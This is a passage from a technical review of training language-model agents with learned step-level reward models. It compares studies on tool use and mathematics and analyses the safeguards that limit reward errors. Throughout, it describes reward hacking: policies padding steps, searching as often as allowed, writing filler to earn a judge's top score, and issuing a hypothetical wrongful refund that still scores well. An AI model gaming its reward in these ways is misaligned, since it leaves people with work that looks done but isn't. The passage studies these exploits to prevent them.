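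The PRM trained without human labels has an average F1 score of 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on human labels. Their policies learned to exploit the human-labelled PRM even though it was better at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 4 points more on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM than after training on right answers. The two PRMs have different base models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives a reason not to choose a reward model by benchmark accuracy alone.

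The two projects got different results from adding rewards for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable under the minimum rule. In the later experiments, the same mixture didn't stop any policy from exploiting the PRM trained on human labels, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to exploit it earlier than without the mixture. The PRMs had different base models, and the later team suggests that checking answers on a larger share of problems, or using different weights, might have worked better.

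### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

The best-known decision against PRMs is that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's development, lists DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning PRMs early: in general reasoning, it is hard to define a fine-grained step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a system for retraining it. For the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a learned model that scored the helpfulness of whole answers.

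Some of these reasons have since weakened. An agent's steps are easier to define than steps of free reasoning, because each tool call and its result form a natural unit. But a policy can exploit the definition of a step, as the one that stopped writing blank lines did, and an agent could similarly put several decisions into one turn. Judging steps has improved in mathematics, but in tool use even the best judge in Fan and colleagues' tests often misidentified the first error.

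The runs that finished without hacking are evidence against the claim that it happens "inevitably", at least in training of that length. Retraining a PRM also takes fewer resources now when no human labels are needed, and training the unsupervised PRM took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors. DeepSeek itself returned to learned graders with DeepSeekMath-V2, though that grader scores whole proofs rather than single steps.

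All the measured runs on step scores described here used mathematics problems and policies of at most 7 billion parameters. They show that these exploits can occur, but not how often they would occur in tool use. An airline's agent rewarded by the sum of its step scores could look up the same booking eight times, and one rewarded by the minimum could look it up once and stop. In both cases the tools would return real results, which give a reward model more to check than written reasoning does. But Choudhury saw an agent's success rate fall while it trained on AgentPRM's scores, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics.

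## What happened when tool-using agents were trained on learned step rewards

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used learned process scores to train agents that search the web, run code, call software functions or play a text game, and all four reported gains. Most of the gains measured against training on outcomes alone were modest. Several disappeared when the learned score had more weight or training ran longer.

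### AgentPRM in a household game

Choudhury trained agents with AgentPRM in ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. A typical goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1", reads what it finds there and has 30 moves to finish. The policy and the PRM both started from a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. During training, the policy proposed alternative responses at a given point in a game, the PRM ranked them, and the update made the better-ranked one more likely. The policy received no other reward, so wins and losses affected it only through the Monte Carlo labels used to train the PRM.

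| Agent | Success (%) | Success when the PRM picks from 16 responses per turn (%) | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 67.9 | 14.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 14.0 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 12.6 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 12.7 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 134 games, which would mean the agent went from 87 wins to 118. That increase is far too large to be luck, although only three of the extra wins came from the third round. The study shows that an agent can learn a great deal from a learned step reward. But it didn't train an agent directly on wins and losses for comparison, so it doesn't show that an agent learns more from step rewards than it would from outcomes.

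Choudhury then looked for reward hacking by training for longer against a PRM built from 10,000 rollouts. The success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70% (about 16 games on a test of this size), while the PRM's average score on validation data kept rising.

One suspected cause of the hacking was too few rollouts, so Choudhury also trained PRMs on 70,000. This comparison provides little evidence. For the larger set, the paper plots success rates from an experiment comparing two loss functions, but not the PRM's scores, so readers can't tell whether score and success eventually diverged there too. The paper also attributes the same main results to 10,000 rollouts in one place and to 70,000 in another. More data probably delays hacking, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

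Choudhury tried to detect the problem without counting wins by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose during training. An ensemble can reveal the problem only if its members disagree about unfamiliar behavior. These PRMs had learned from the same kind of labels, so they probably shared many errors, and splitting the data gave each of them less to learn from. In ALFWorld, a developer can still run the games and count the wins, but an airline with no reliable way to check its refunds would see only the rising score.

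In another run, the noisy labels from 10,000 rollouts cut the success rate from 64% to 32% before it recovered. With the reference policy's advantages mixed into the labels, the success rate rose steadily to 82%.

Choudhury also attributes the plateau at the end of each round to over-optimization, but other experiments in the paper suggest that this explains at most part of it. With the same starting policy and the same PRM, the first round reached 82% instead of 73.9% when half of the training situations came from an expert's games. It reached 84% when the prompt temporarily included an instruction to explore different strategies. Evidently, the policy could have improved further with the first PRM but had rarely tried the actions that would have scored well.

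InversePRM, the variant that learns from an expert's games, did about as well without any outcome reward, reaching 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. A model that only imitated the same 10,000 expert games reached 63.4%. The expert won 91% of the time, so InversePRM had unusually good examples to learn from.

### Scoring each tool call

Ma and colleagues ran the missing comparison. Their Tool-call Reward Model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, scored each tool call between 0 and 1. The agent received that score multiplied by a small weight, plus 1 point for a correct final answer. Some agents answered questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and others solved mathematics problems by writing Python code. The team trained agents with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts, and with the older PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which estimates expected rewards with a second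 network. The weight was 0.01 for GRPO and 0.05 for PPO.

| Task and policy size | Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With tool-call scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B | PPO | 32.75 | 34.93 | 2.18 |
| Search, 3B | GRPO | 42.33 | 43.49 | 1.16 |
| Search, 7B | PPO | 37.94 | 39.95 | 2.01 |
| Search, 7B | GRPO | 46.90 | 48.62 | 1.72 |
| Python, 1.5B | PPO | 41.47 | 43.49 | 2.02 |
| Python, 1.5B | GRPO | 43.18 | 45.42 | 2.24 |
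| Python, 7B | PPO | 51.76 | 53.35 | 1.59 |
| Python, 7B | GRPO | 52.19 | 53.70 | 1.51 |

All eight averages went up, which suggests that the tool-call scores had an effect. A 7B agent that worked with several kinds of software, such as library and travel systems, also improved, from 39.7 to 43.3. Agents trained only on search did better with Python too when their training included tool-call scores, by 2.8 points with PPO and 4.6 with GRPO. Using the scores made each training step take 8.8% longer. The effect is small compared with that of other choices a developer makes, such as switching the 3B search agent from PPO to GRPO, which added 9.6 points.

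The gain also depended on getting several details right. For the 3B search agent under PPO, Ma and colleagues tried ten versions of the extra reward:

| Extra reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tool-call scores, weight 0.05 | 34.93 |
| Tool-call scores, weight 0.1 | 34.14 |
| Tool-call scores merged into one score per trajectory | 33.58 |
| **None (outcome reward only)** | **32.75** |
| Scores for necessity only | 32.29 |
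| Tool-call scores, weight 0.01 | 32.17 |
| Scores from AgentPRM-style labels | 31.86 |
| Scores for quality only | 31.07 |
| StepSearch, which rewards relevant and informative queries | 30.66 |
| Tool-call scores, weight 0.3 | 30.56 |
| A model that scores the whole trajectory | 29.90 |

Seven of the ten did worse than no extra reward. The main results use the best of four weights, and the team compared those weights on the same question sets it used to report the gains, so some of the 2.18-point gain is probably luck. The run with a weight of 0.01 gives a rough idea of how much. A weight that small should barely change training, but the result still moved by 0.6 points, about half of the smallest gain in the first table.

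The whole-trajectory model at the bottom of the list raised scores on simple questions, for example from 35.9 to 40.9 on PopQA. But it lowered scores on questions that require several facts, such as those in Bamboogle, where the score fell from 24.8 to 9.6. Ma and colleagues suggest that scoring entire trajectories adds noise. Noise alone doesn't obviously explain the gains on simple questions, so the model may also have favored the kind of search that suits them.

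### An agent that learned to search less

Developers using GRPO have to decide which scores to compare with each other. The version in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes all the step scores from a group of attempts together. When Ma and colleagues did this with step scores for tool calls, the agent learned to make fewer calls.

The cause was that the reward model gave later calls lower scores. One poor search tends to lead to another, so the third call in an attempt is on average worse than the first. Suppose that three attempts at the same question each make three calls, with these invented scores:

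| Attempt | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The mean of all nine scores is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.18. Normalizing them together gives:

| Attempt | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.64 | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| B | +1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| C | +0.55 | −0.55 | −1.64 |

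Attempt A's third call gets a negative reward even though it was the best third call of the three attempts, while Attempt C's first call gets a positive reward despite being the worst first call. A third call lowers the agent's reward by 1.10 on average, so the easiest way to get more reward is to stop after the first or second. This incentive comes from comparing calls made at different points in the task, even though the reward model's scores may all be accurate.

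To remedy this, Ma and colleagues normalized rewards turn by turn, comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. In the example, all of A's calls then get +1.22, all of B's get 0 and all of C's get −1.22. The rewards at each turn now average zero, so making another call is not penalized in itself. An attempt is rewarded for making a better call than the other attempts did at the same turn.

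Agents trained with turn-by-turn scores made 2.72 tool calls per question, against 2.36 with pooled scores. The difference was largest on simple questions. On Natural Questions, which usually need one fact, agents made 2.59 calls with turn-by-turn scores and 1.99 with pooled scores, while on the multi-step MuSiQue they made 3.19 and 3.01. The paper labels these counts as PPO results, but they presumably come from GRPO, because PPO has no groups to normalize. Accuracy was 42.5% with turn-by-turn scores and 41.2% with pooled scores. Neither figure matches the main results, so the settings may have differed. If they are comparable with the outcome-only score of 42.3%, adding pooled tool-call scores lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and adding turn-by-turn scores raised it by only 0.2.

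Turn-by-turn normalization has its own weaknesses. The search agents made five attempts at each question, and often only a few reached a fourth call. If two do, their rewards are equal and opposite, so scores of 0.81 and 0.80 are treated the same as 0.9 and 0.1. If only one does, there is nothing to compare it with. The method also discards the information that late calls tend to be poor. When a third search wastes time, only the reward for the final answer can train the agent to skip it.

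### An agent that learned to search more

PPO doesn't normalize within groups, so here the incentive is reversed and favors more tool calls. The tool-call score is never negative, and each additional call adds to the reward. With a weight of 0.05, five perfect calls, the maximum allowed, add 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. With a weight of 0.3 they add 1.5, so an agent that searches well and answers wrongly can receive more reward than one that answers correctly without searching. Summing step scores caused the same problem in the mathematics experiments, and it may well explain why the result at 0.3 fell below the outcome-only run.

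Padding was clearest when the agent was rewarded for quality alone, because a well-phrased search earned points whether or not the agent needed the information. The trained agent averaged 3.96 calls per question, with averages from 3.93 to 3.99 across the seven question sets. In one published example, it makes four calls and answers in the fifth round, so four may have been the most it could make. It apparently searched as often as the rules allowed, however easy the question. When the reward also counted necessity, the average fell to 2.75 and ranged from 2.37 to 3.35 across the sets. The necessity label thus did much to prevent this exploit, although DeepSeek-R1 didn't always assign it correctly.

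Neither label can prevent tool-call hacking, in which the agent makes the expected call and then ignores the result. The Tool-call Reward Model scores a call before the agent acts on the result. An airline agent could therefore look up the fare conditions, read that the fare is non-refundable, issue the refund anyway and still get a full score for the lookup. Only the outcome reward or a low score for the refund call could correct this.

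Agents can ignore search results even when trained without step rewards. In another published example, an agent trained only on outcomes searches for who wrote a country song. According to the result, Kostas wrote it and Travis Tritt recorded it. The agent then searches for Kostas and answers "Travis Tritt". The agent trained with tool-call scores answers correctly after one search. The team chose this single example, and it doesn't show how often either agent ignored what it had found.

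### A judge with the answer key

*AWPO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a prompted LLM judge instead of a trained reward model. It split recorded tool-use conversations into single decisions, in which the policy saw the conversation up to some point and had to produce the next call. A program compared that call with the correct one and awarded up to 2 points for the right format, tool names and parameters. The judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, awarded up to 1 more point for the reasoning.

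This judge had far more information than the ones that accepted false claims in earlier sections. It was instructed to compare the agent's reasoning with reference reasoning written by another model, and to treat the correct tool calls as "the absolute standard". In the airline example, such references would have shown that the agent should have checked the fare. But the method only works where references exist for every step, and it favors the particular way of doing a task that the references use. It also repeats some of the program's work, since tool choice and parameters make up 55% of the judge's criteria.

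Lin and colleagues expected trouble from simply adding the two rewards, and they used a gate to control how much the judge counted. For each group of attempts they normalized the program's reward and the combined reward separately, and mixed the two advantages:

advantage = d × [ (1 − w) × outcome advantage + w × combined advantage ]

Here d gives extra weight to tasks of medium difficulty, and w depends on how widely the two rewards vary within the group:

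w = spread of combined reward / (spread of outcome reward + spread of combined reward)

The gate sets w to zero when the group already gets the maximum outcome reward, or when w exceeds a preset cap. Another rule allows only smaller updates when w is high.

The results below are percentages for multi-turn tasks on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. The fourth column shows the best of several training methods that used no judge.

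| Policy | Before training | Plain GRPO, no judge | Best method without a judge | Judge without the gate | Full AWPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.6 | 15.5 | 17.1 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 48.0 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 36.0 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 40.5 |

Removing the gate lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.0 points. Without it, using the judge never beat the best method that had no judge, and the 4B model ended almost exactly where it started. That was still better than plain GRPO, which made this model considerably worse.

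It's harder to tell how much the judge contributed to the full system. Removing the weight for medium difficulty lowered the 4B model's score by 7.5 points, more than removing the gate did, and that weight depends only on the program's reward. Lin and colleagues don't report a run that drops the judge but keeps the difficulty weight and the smaller updates, so the other components could account for most of the 10.5-point difference between plain GRPO and AWPO.

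The gate's formula can also defeat its purpose, which Lin and colleagues describe as bringing in the judge when the outcome reward barely distinguishes between attempts. If all the attempts get exactly the same outcome reward, its spread is zero and w is almost 1. Any cap below 1 then closes the gate, which excludes the judge where it would matter most, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A cap of 1 or more would never close the gate, so it would have no effect.

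### Scores for whole trajectories

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained a judge called Agent-RRM, which reads a complete trajectory and writes an analysis, a critique and a score between 0 and 1. It judges the process but gives no separate rewards for steps, partly because the team considers step-level rewards expensive to label and easy to hack. They trained the judge on assessments by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and it works without the correct answer. The judge and the agent both started from Qwen3-8B. The agent had six tools, including web search, a browser and a Python interpreter.

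One version of the agent, Reagent-R, trained on the correctness of the answer plus 0.3 times the judge's score. Another, Reagent-U, also used the critiques during training: it read the critique of its first attempt at each question, tried again, and learned from both attempts.

| Test | Correctness only | Plus score (Reagent-R) | Plus score and critiques (Reagent-U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text questions | 34.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
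| WebWalkerQA | 43.5 | 45.3 | 46.2 |
| xbench | 32.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.8 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Bamboogle | 61.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| MuSiQue | 28.1 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 |

Across twelve tests, the score alone changed results by −0.4 to +11.2 points, with a median gain of 2.5. Several tests are small. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a 103-question test, so the gain from 34.0 to 36.9 amounts to three questions. Reagent-R solved four more easy questions and two more hard ones, but three fewer of medium difficulty. The gain on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30. The gains on xbench and Bamboogle are more substantial.

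On GAIA, the critiques seem to have helped at least as much as the score, adding another seven correct answers. But Reagent-U also generated twice as many attempts as Reagent-R during training, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts.

### The learned reward at full weight or on its own

Of the systems covered here, only Choudhury's AgentPRM and InversePRM trained the policy on the learned score alone. AgentPRM produced both the largest improvement and the clearest case of reward hacking. The other three teams kept a reward for the correct result in every run they report.

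Giving the step reward a high weight reduced or eliminated its benefit in these experiments. Ma and colleagues' PPO agent did best at a weight of 0.05 and fell below the outcome-only run at 0.3. With GRPO, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the gain from 1.16 points to 0.07. Fan, Feng and colleagues found that performance levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5, the highest weight they tested. When Lin and colleagues counted the judge's score in full, without gating, their method lost most or all of its advantage over methods without a judge.

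The numbers can't be compared directly, because a weight of 0.3 has different effects in different designs. Fan, Feng and colleagues add the two rewards first and normalize afterwards. As long as the weight is below 1, a correct answer with the worst possible score from the judge still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer with the best. But when all attempts at a question fail, the judge's scores alone determine the advantages, and the weight has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. For example, if the judge gives four failed attempts 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whether the weight is 0.3, 0.01 or 100.

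Ma and colleagues train their agents with GRPO and normalize the learned scores before applying the weight, so even when all attempts fail, these scores count for only a hundredth of what an outcome reward would. This limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it also gives up much of what step rewards are meant to provide, a useful signal when every attempt fails.

This may be why a judge with a nominal weight of 0.3 worked for one team while a reward model with the same weight failed for another, but the algorithms, tasks and reward models also differed. Nobody has yet compared the two orders of operation with everything else fixed.

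### What limits the evidence

| Study | Environment | Policy size | Source of the learned reward | Reported gain | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury, AgentPRM | ALFWorld | 3B | PRM trained on the results of rollouts | 64.9% to 88.1%, with no outcome-only comparison | Success fell from 82% to 70% while the score rose |
| Choudhury, InversePRM | ALFWorld | 3B | PRM trained on an expert's games | 64.9% to 86.6%, with no outcome-only comparison | None reported |
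| Ma and colleagues | Wikipedia search, Python, other software | 1.5B to 7B | Classifier trained on an LLM's labels, plus answer check | 1.2 to 2.2 points on search and Python | Fewer calls with pooled scores, padding with quality scores |
| Lin and colleagues | Recorded tool conversations | 1.7B to 8B | Prompted judge with references, plus rules | 3.1 to 10.5 points over plain GRPO | Most or all of the advantage lost without the gate |
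| Fan, Feng and colleagues | Web, Python, files, images, audio | 8B | Trained judge of whole trajectories, plus answer check | −0.4 to +11.2 points | Slight decline at weight 0.5 |

No policy in the table has more than 8 billion parameters. A stronger agent might need step rewards less, because it succeeds often enough to learn from outcomes. It might also find exploits that a smaller one would miss. These studies can't show which effect is larger.

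In nearly all of these environments, a program or a known answer could also show whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers noticed the failures because they had this check, and three of the four teams used it as part of the reward. Learned step rewards would be most valuable where no such check exists, but InversePRM is the only experiment here that trained without one, and Choudhury still used the success rate in ALFWorld to judge whether the method was working. None of the agents faced tasks like the airline's, where one wrong step moves money and the agent may not have read the document that contains the rules.

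The tables in these papers give one number for each configuration, with no range across repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different agents from the same settings, so gains of 1 or 2 points need to be repeated before anyone relies on them. Ma and colleagues' eight consistent averages partly make up for the missing ranges. Two of the papers have passed peer review, Ma and colleagues' for ICLR 2026 and Fan, Feng and colleagues' for the Findings of ACL 2026, but reviewers don't usually repeat the training.

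Each team was also testing its own method, and the methods looked weaker in other teams' papers. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, training on AgentPRM-style labels scored below training on outcomes alone, although the task was different from Choudhury's. Fan, Feng and colleagues list two more systems with process rewards, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. Atom-Searcher has an untrained LLM score the agent's steps, and PPR scores them against a fixed set of principles. On four sets of questions, Atom-Searcher averages 55.6, against 59.4 for ARPO, a same-sized system they list without process rewards. PPR averages 31.6, against 36.1 for Search-R1, which trains on outcomes. The systems may differ in training data and in how their developers graded answers, so these gaps are weak evidence against process rewards.

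A team that adds a step reward and finds no improvement has little reason to publish the result. In these studies, the null and negative results appear as rows in tables meant to show that the final design was the right one.

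## Safeguards for training with a fallible reward model

Developers can limit the damage from a reward model's errors even when they can't remove them. The tool-use experiments relied partly on small reward weights and turn-by-turn normalization. Other methods count the scores only on certain attempts, convert the scores so that they cancel over a whole attempt, look for the reward model's weaknesses before training starts, or retrain it along with the policy. Researchers have tested most of these only on mathematics.

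### Counting process scores only for correct answers

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, using scores from an LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The judge read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and gave 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor flaws and 0 for fatal ones. They call this a process reward, although the judge graded each solution as a whole rather than step by step.

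With the judge's score as the only reward, accuracy on the OlympiadBench test rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. The solutions then grew much longer, because longer ones scored higher, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's average score reached its maximum of 1.0. The policy ended up writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

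The simplest gate multiplies the judge's score by the outcome reward, so that a wrong answer always gets 0. This prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, hardly more than the 46.3% from rewarding correct answers alone. Tan and colleagues did better by normalizing the two rewards separately:

outcome advantage = (outcome reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

process advantage = (judge's score − mean of correct attempts) / standard deviation of correct attempts

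The total advantage is the sum of the two. The process advantage is 0 for wrong attempts, and for the whole group if fewer than two attempts are correct. Here is how the three rules treat an invented group of four:

| Attempt | Outcome only | Multiplied rewards | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge's score 1 | +1.00 | +1.51 | +2.00 |
| Correct, judge's score 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.30 | 0 |
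| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

Separate normalization reached 51.3%. Across five models and six benchmarks, it beat the outcome reward in 28 of 30 comparisons. The judge's scores seem to provide useful information, because replacing them with random scores gave worse results than the outcome reward alone. Rewarding length among correct answers briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%.

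Tan and colleagues attribute the plateau of outcome-only training to groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. They attribute the plateau of the multiplied reward partly to groups in which every attempt is correct. But by their own formulas, multiplication and separate normalization give identical advantages in those groups, because the outcome advantage is 0 and only the judge's score, normalized over the whole group, remains. The gap between 46.7% and 51.3% must therefore start in groups that mix correct and wrong answers, where the table shows that separate normalization distinguishes more sharply between the two correct attempts.

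That sharper distinction is harmful when the judge is wrong. Suppose seven of eight attempts are correct, and the judge scores six of them 1 and the seventh 0.5. The seventh gets a total advantage of −2.07, close to the wrong attempt's −2.65. The judge agreed with human graders on 94.6% of the solutions with correct answers, so such mistakes were probably uncommon. A judge scoring customer-service agents without a reference solution would probably make more. Tan and colleagues haven't tested the method on tool use.

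### Using the process reward model only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gates in the opposite way. If some attempts in a group succeed and others fail, it ignores the PRM and uses the ordinary outcome advantage. If all of them fail, it credits each step with its own PRM score plus those of all later steps, normalized over all the steps in the group. Groups in which every attempt fails are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset.

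The table shows accuracy for that policy after training. AMC is one of six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average of six benchmarks | AMC | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8 | 15.1 | 26.7 |
| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6 | 15.7 | 28.8 |
| Product of PRM step scores | 10.0 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| Product of PRM step scores, with the gate | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
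| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | 7.2 | 24.5 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

The gate clearly protects the policy, since removing it lowered the average by 6 points in one design and 17 in the other. The benefit of adding the PRM at all is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20%, but this is an average of relative gains. VeriGate leads GRPO by 3.0 percentage points, mostly because of AMC, where its lead is about ten problems if the test has 83, as the percentages suggest. On the other five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO did better without a PRM. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate led GRPO by 1.6 points.

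Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by raising all the step credits in a group by the same amount, because normalization removes the change. This doesn't protect against behavior that raises the credits of some attempts more than others. For example, a group might contain two failed attempts, one with three real steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one with eight empty steps scored 0.9 each. The first real step gets a credit of 2.4 and the first empty step gets 7.2, while the average credit over all eleven steps is 3.4. All three real steps get negative advantages, and five of the empty ones get positive advantages. Training therefore still rewards padding in failed groups, as it does whenever an algorithm sums step scores.

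On a set of hard problems, Agrawal and colleagues compared a policy trained with VeriGate to one trained with the product of PRM scores. The VeriGate policy scored lower on the PRM used in training (0.20 against 0.51) but higher on a different PRM (0.14 against 0.03), which suggests it exploited the training PRM less. However, it didn't solve more of the problems, and both policies answered under 2% correctly.

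PAPO's gate assumes that a judge can rank the reasoning behind correct answers, while VeriGate's assumes that a PRM can rank failed attempts at hard problems. The second assumption is riskier because, in Agrawal and colleagues' own analysis, PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets.

In the refund example, where only attempt A succeeds, neither gate would use the lenient judge's scores. Without attempt A, a model trained with PAPO would learn nothing from the group, and VeriGate would probably reinforce the wrongful refund because the judge rated its steps highest. Both methods also need a reliable check of the final result. Agrawal and colleagues say tool use is untested, so the gate in *AWPO*, which uses a different rule, is still the one with direct evidence from tool calls.

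### Rewards that cancel over an attempt

Potential-based shaping pays the agent for changes in a score instead of for the score itself. It needs a potential Φ, a number for each situation the agent can be in, such as a PRM's estimate of the chance of success. When a step takes the agent from one situation to the next, the added reward is

F = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted sum is

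[γΦ₁ − Φ₀] + γ[γΦ₂ − Φ₁] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ_T − Φ_(T−1)] = γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. If γ = 1 and the final potential is set to 0, the total is −Φ₀, whatever the agent does. In these invented attempts, the potential starts at 0.2:

| Attempt | Potentials | Added rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful steps, then the answer | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.2 |
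| Seven empty steps, then the answer | 0.2 until the answer, then 0 | 0 seven times, −0.2 | −0.2 |
| One overrated step, then the answer | 0.2, 0.9, 0 | +0.7, −0.9 | −0.2 |

The empty steps earn nothing, and the agent loses the gain from the overrated step when it finishes. The final potential must be 0, because if the reward model could rate the final situation 0.9, the third agent would keep 0.7. More generally, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in a 1999 paper that shaping of this form doesn't change which policies are best.

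The protection also removes much of the benefit expected from step scores. If GRPO uses one total per attempt, every attempt at the same task gets the same −0.2, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If the algorithm credits a step with all the rewards that follow, the shaping adds −Φ of the current situation, which doesn't depend on what the agent does next. A good potential can then make learning less noisy, but it doesn't favor one next step over another.

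PRM scores don't come in this form, so *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) adapts two methods for converting them. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching, assumes γ = 1 and subtracts an attempt's average step score from each of its steps. Eight empty steps scored 0.9 each then get 0. Accurate scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the refund become +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which also sum to 0. The other method, ADOPS, adjusts scores only where they would change the ranking. It lowers a wrong attempt's total below that of the best correct attempt, and raises the totals of correct attempts that the PRM had scored too low.

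Forbes and colleagues applied both corrections to VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions in which each line of reasoning is scored 1 or −1. When the original scores were added to the outcome reward, about 30% of the attempts with the highest total for their question gave a wrong answer. After either correction, none did. The corrections guarantee this by design, since they make a wrong attempt score below a correct one. The 30% is more informative because it measures how often the uncorrected sum favors a wrong attempt. Forbes and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected scores, and the dataset contains no tool use.

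### What group normalization does to the guarantee

The theorem concerns the sum of the rewards, but some versions of GRPO normalize each step reward before adding them up. The first two attempts in the table above both total −0.2, and their eleven step rewards have a mean of −0.036 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Subtracting the negative mean adds a little to every step reward, so the attempt with more steps gains more. After normalization, the attempt with two useful steps totals −0.33 and the one with seven empty steps totals +0.33.

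Generalized Reward Matching avoids this problem because each attempt's scores already average 0. But it can still reinforce an empty step when the algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward, as the step-level version in *DeepSeekMath* does. If two real steps scored 0.5 precede an empty step scored 0.9, the empty step gets +0.27 even before division by the standard deviation. The two earlier steps get a combined −0.27, which brings the total to 0 but doesn't reduce the empty step's credit.

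Dividing by the standard deviation can do even more damage. Wang (2026) found this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using agents that played the household game ALFWorld and shopped in a simulated web store. At each step, the agent also predicted simple facts about what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in that score. This reward could add at most 0.1 over a whole game, while winning the household game was worth 10.

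All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the standard normalization collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about 0%. In groups where every attempt failed, dividing by the standard deviation could cancel the prediction reward's small weight, as in Fan, Feng and colleagues' design. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore didn't help, and success ended between 0% and 1% at all three weights Wang compared. Removing only that division restored success to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward, but not above it.

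The experiment isn't a direct test of potential-based shaping with a PRM. A program scored the predictions, and the potential depended on the policy's own predictions, which the 1999 theorem doesn't allow. The experiment also comes from a single-author preprint. Even so, the runs show that a statement about the best policy guarantees little about training. The reward for one win was a hundred times the maximum reward for prediction, yet training led the agent away from winning.

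### Retraining the reward model with the policy

Gating and shaping leave the reward model unchanged, so it continues to make the same mistakes. Choudhury's AgentPRM retrains the reward model between rounds. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, update theirs throughout training, on the same attempts as the policy. Their rubric model writes three criteria for each step of a search agent and scores the step against them. Its training target is that the step scores of an attempt add up to the outcome:

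loss = (sum of step scores − outcome reward)²

A model that met this target would give a total of 0 to any attempt with a wrong answer, however many steps it contained. A second term in the loss keeps the wording of the criteria close to that of the starting model. Without it, the rubric model could reduce its loss by writing meaningless criteria that happen to produce scores close to the target.

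Tian and colleagues tested search agents on questions that need several facts. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The frozen PRM is AgentPRM by Xi and colleagues, not Choudhury's system of the same name.

| Test and policy | Outcome reward, better of two systems | Frozen PRM | ARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 38.6 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 | 29.4 | 36.4 |
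| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
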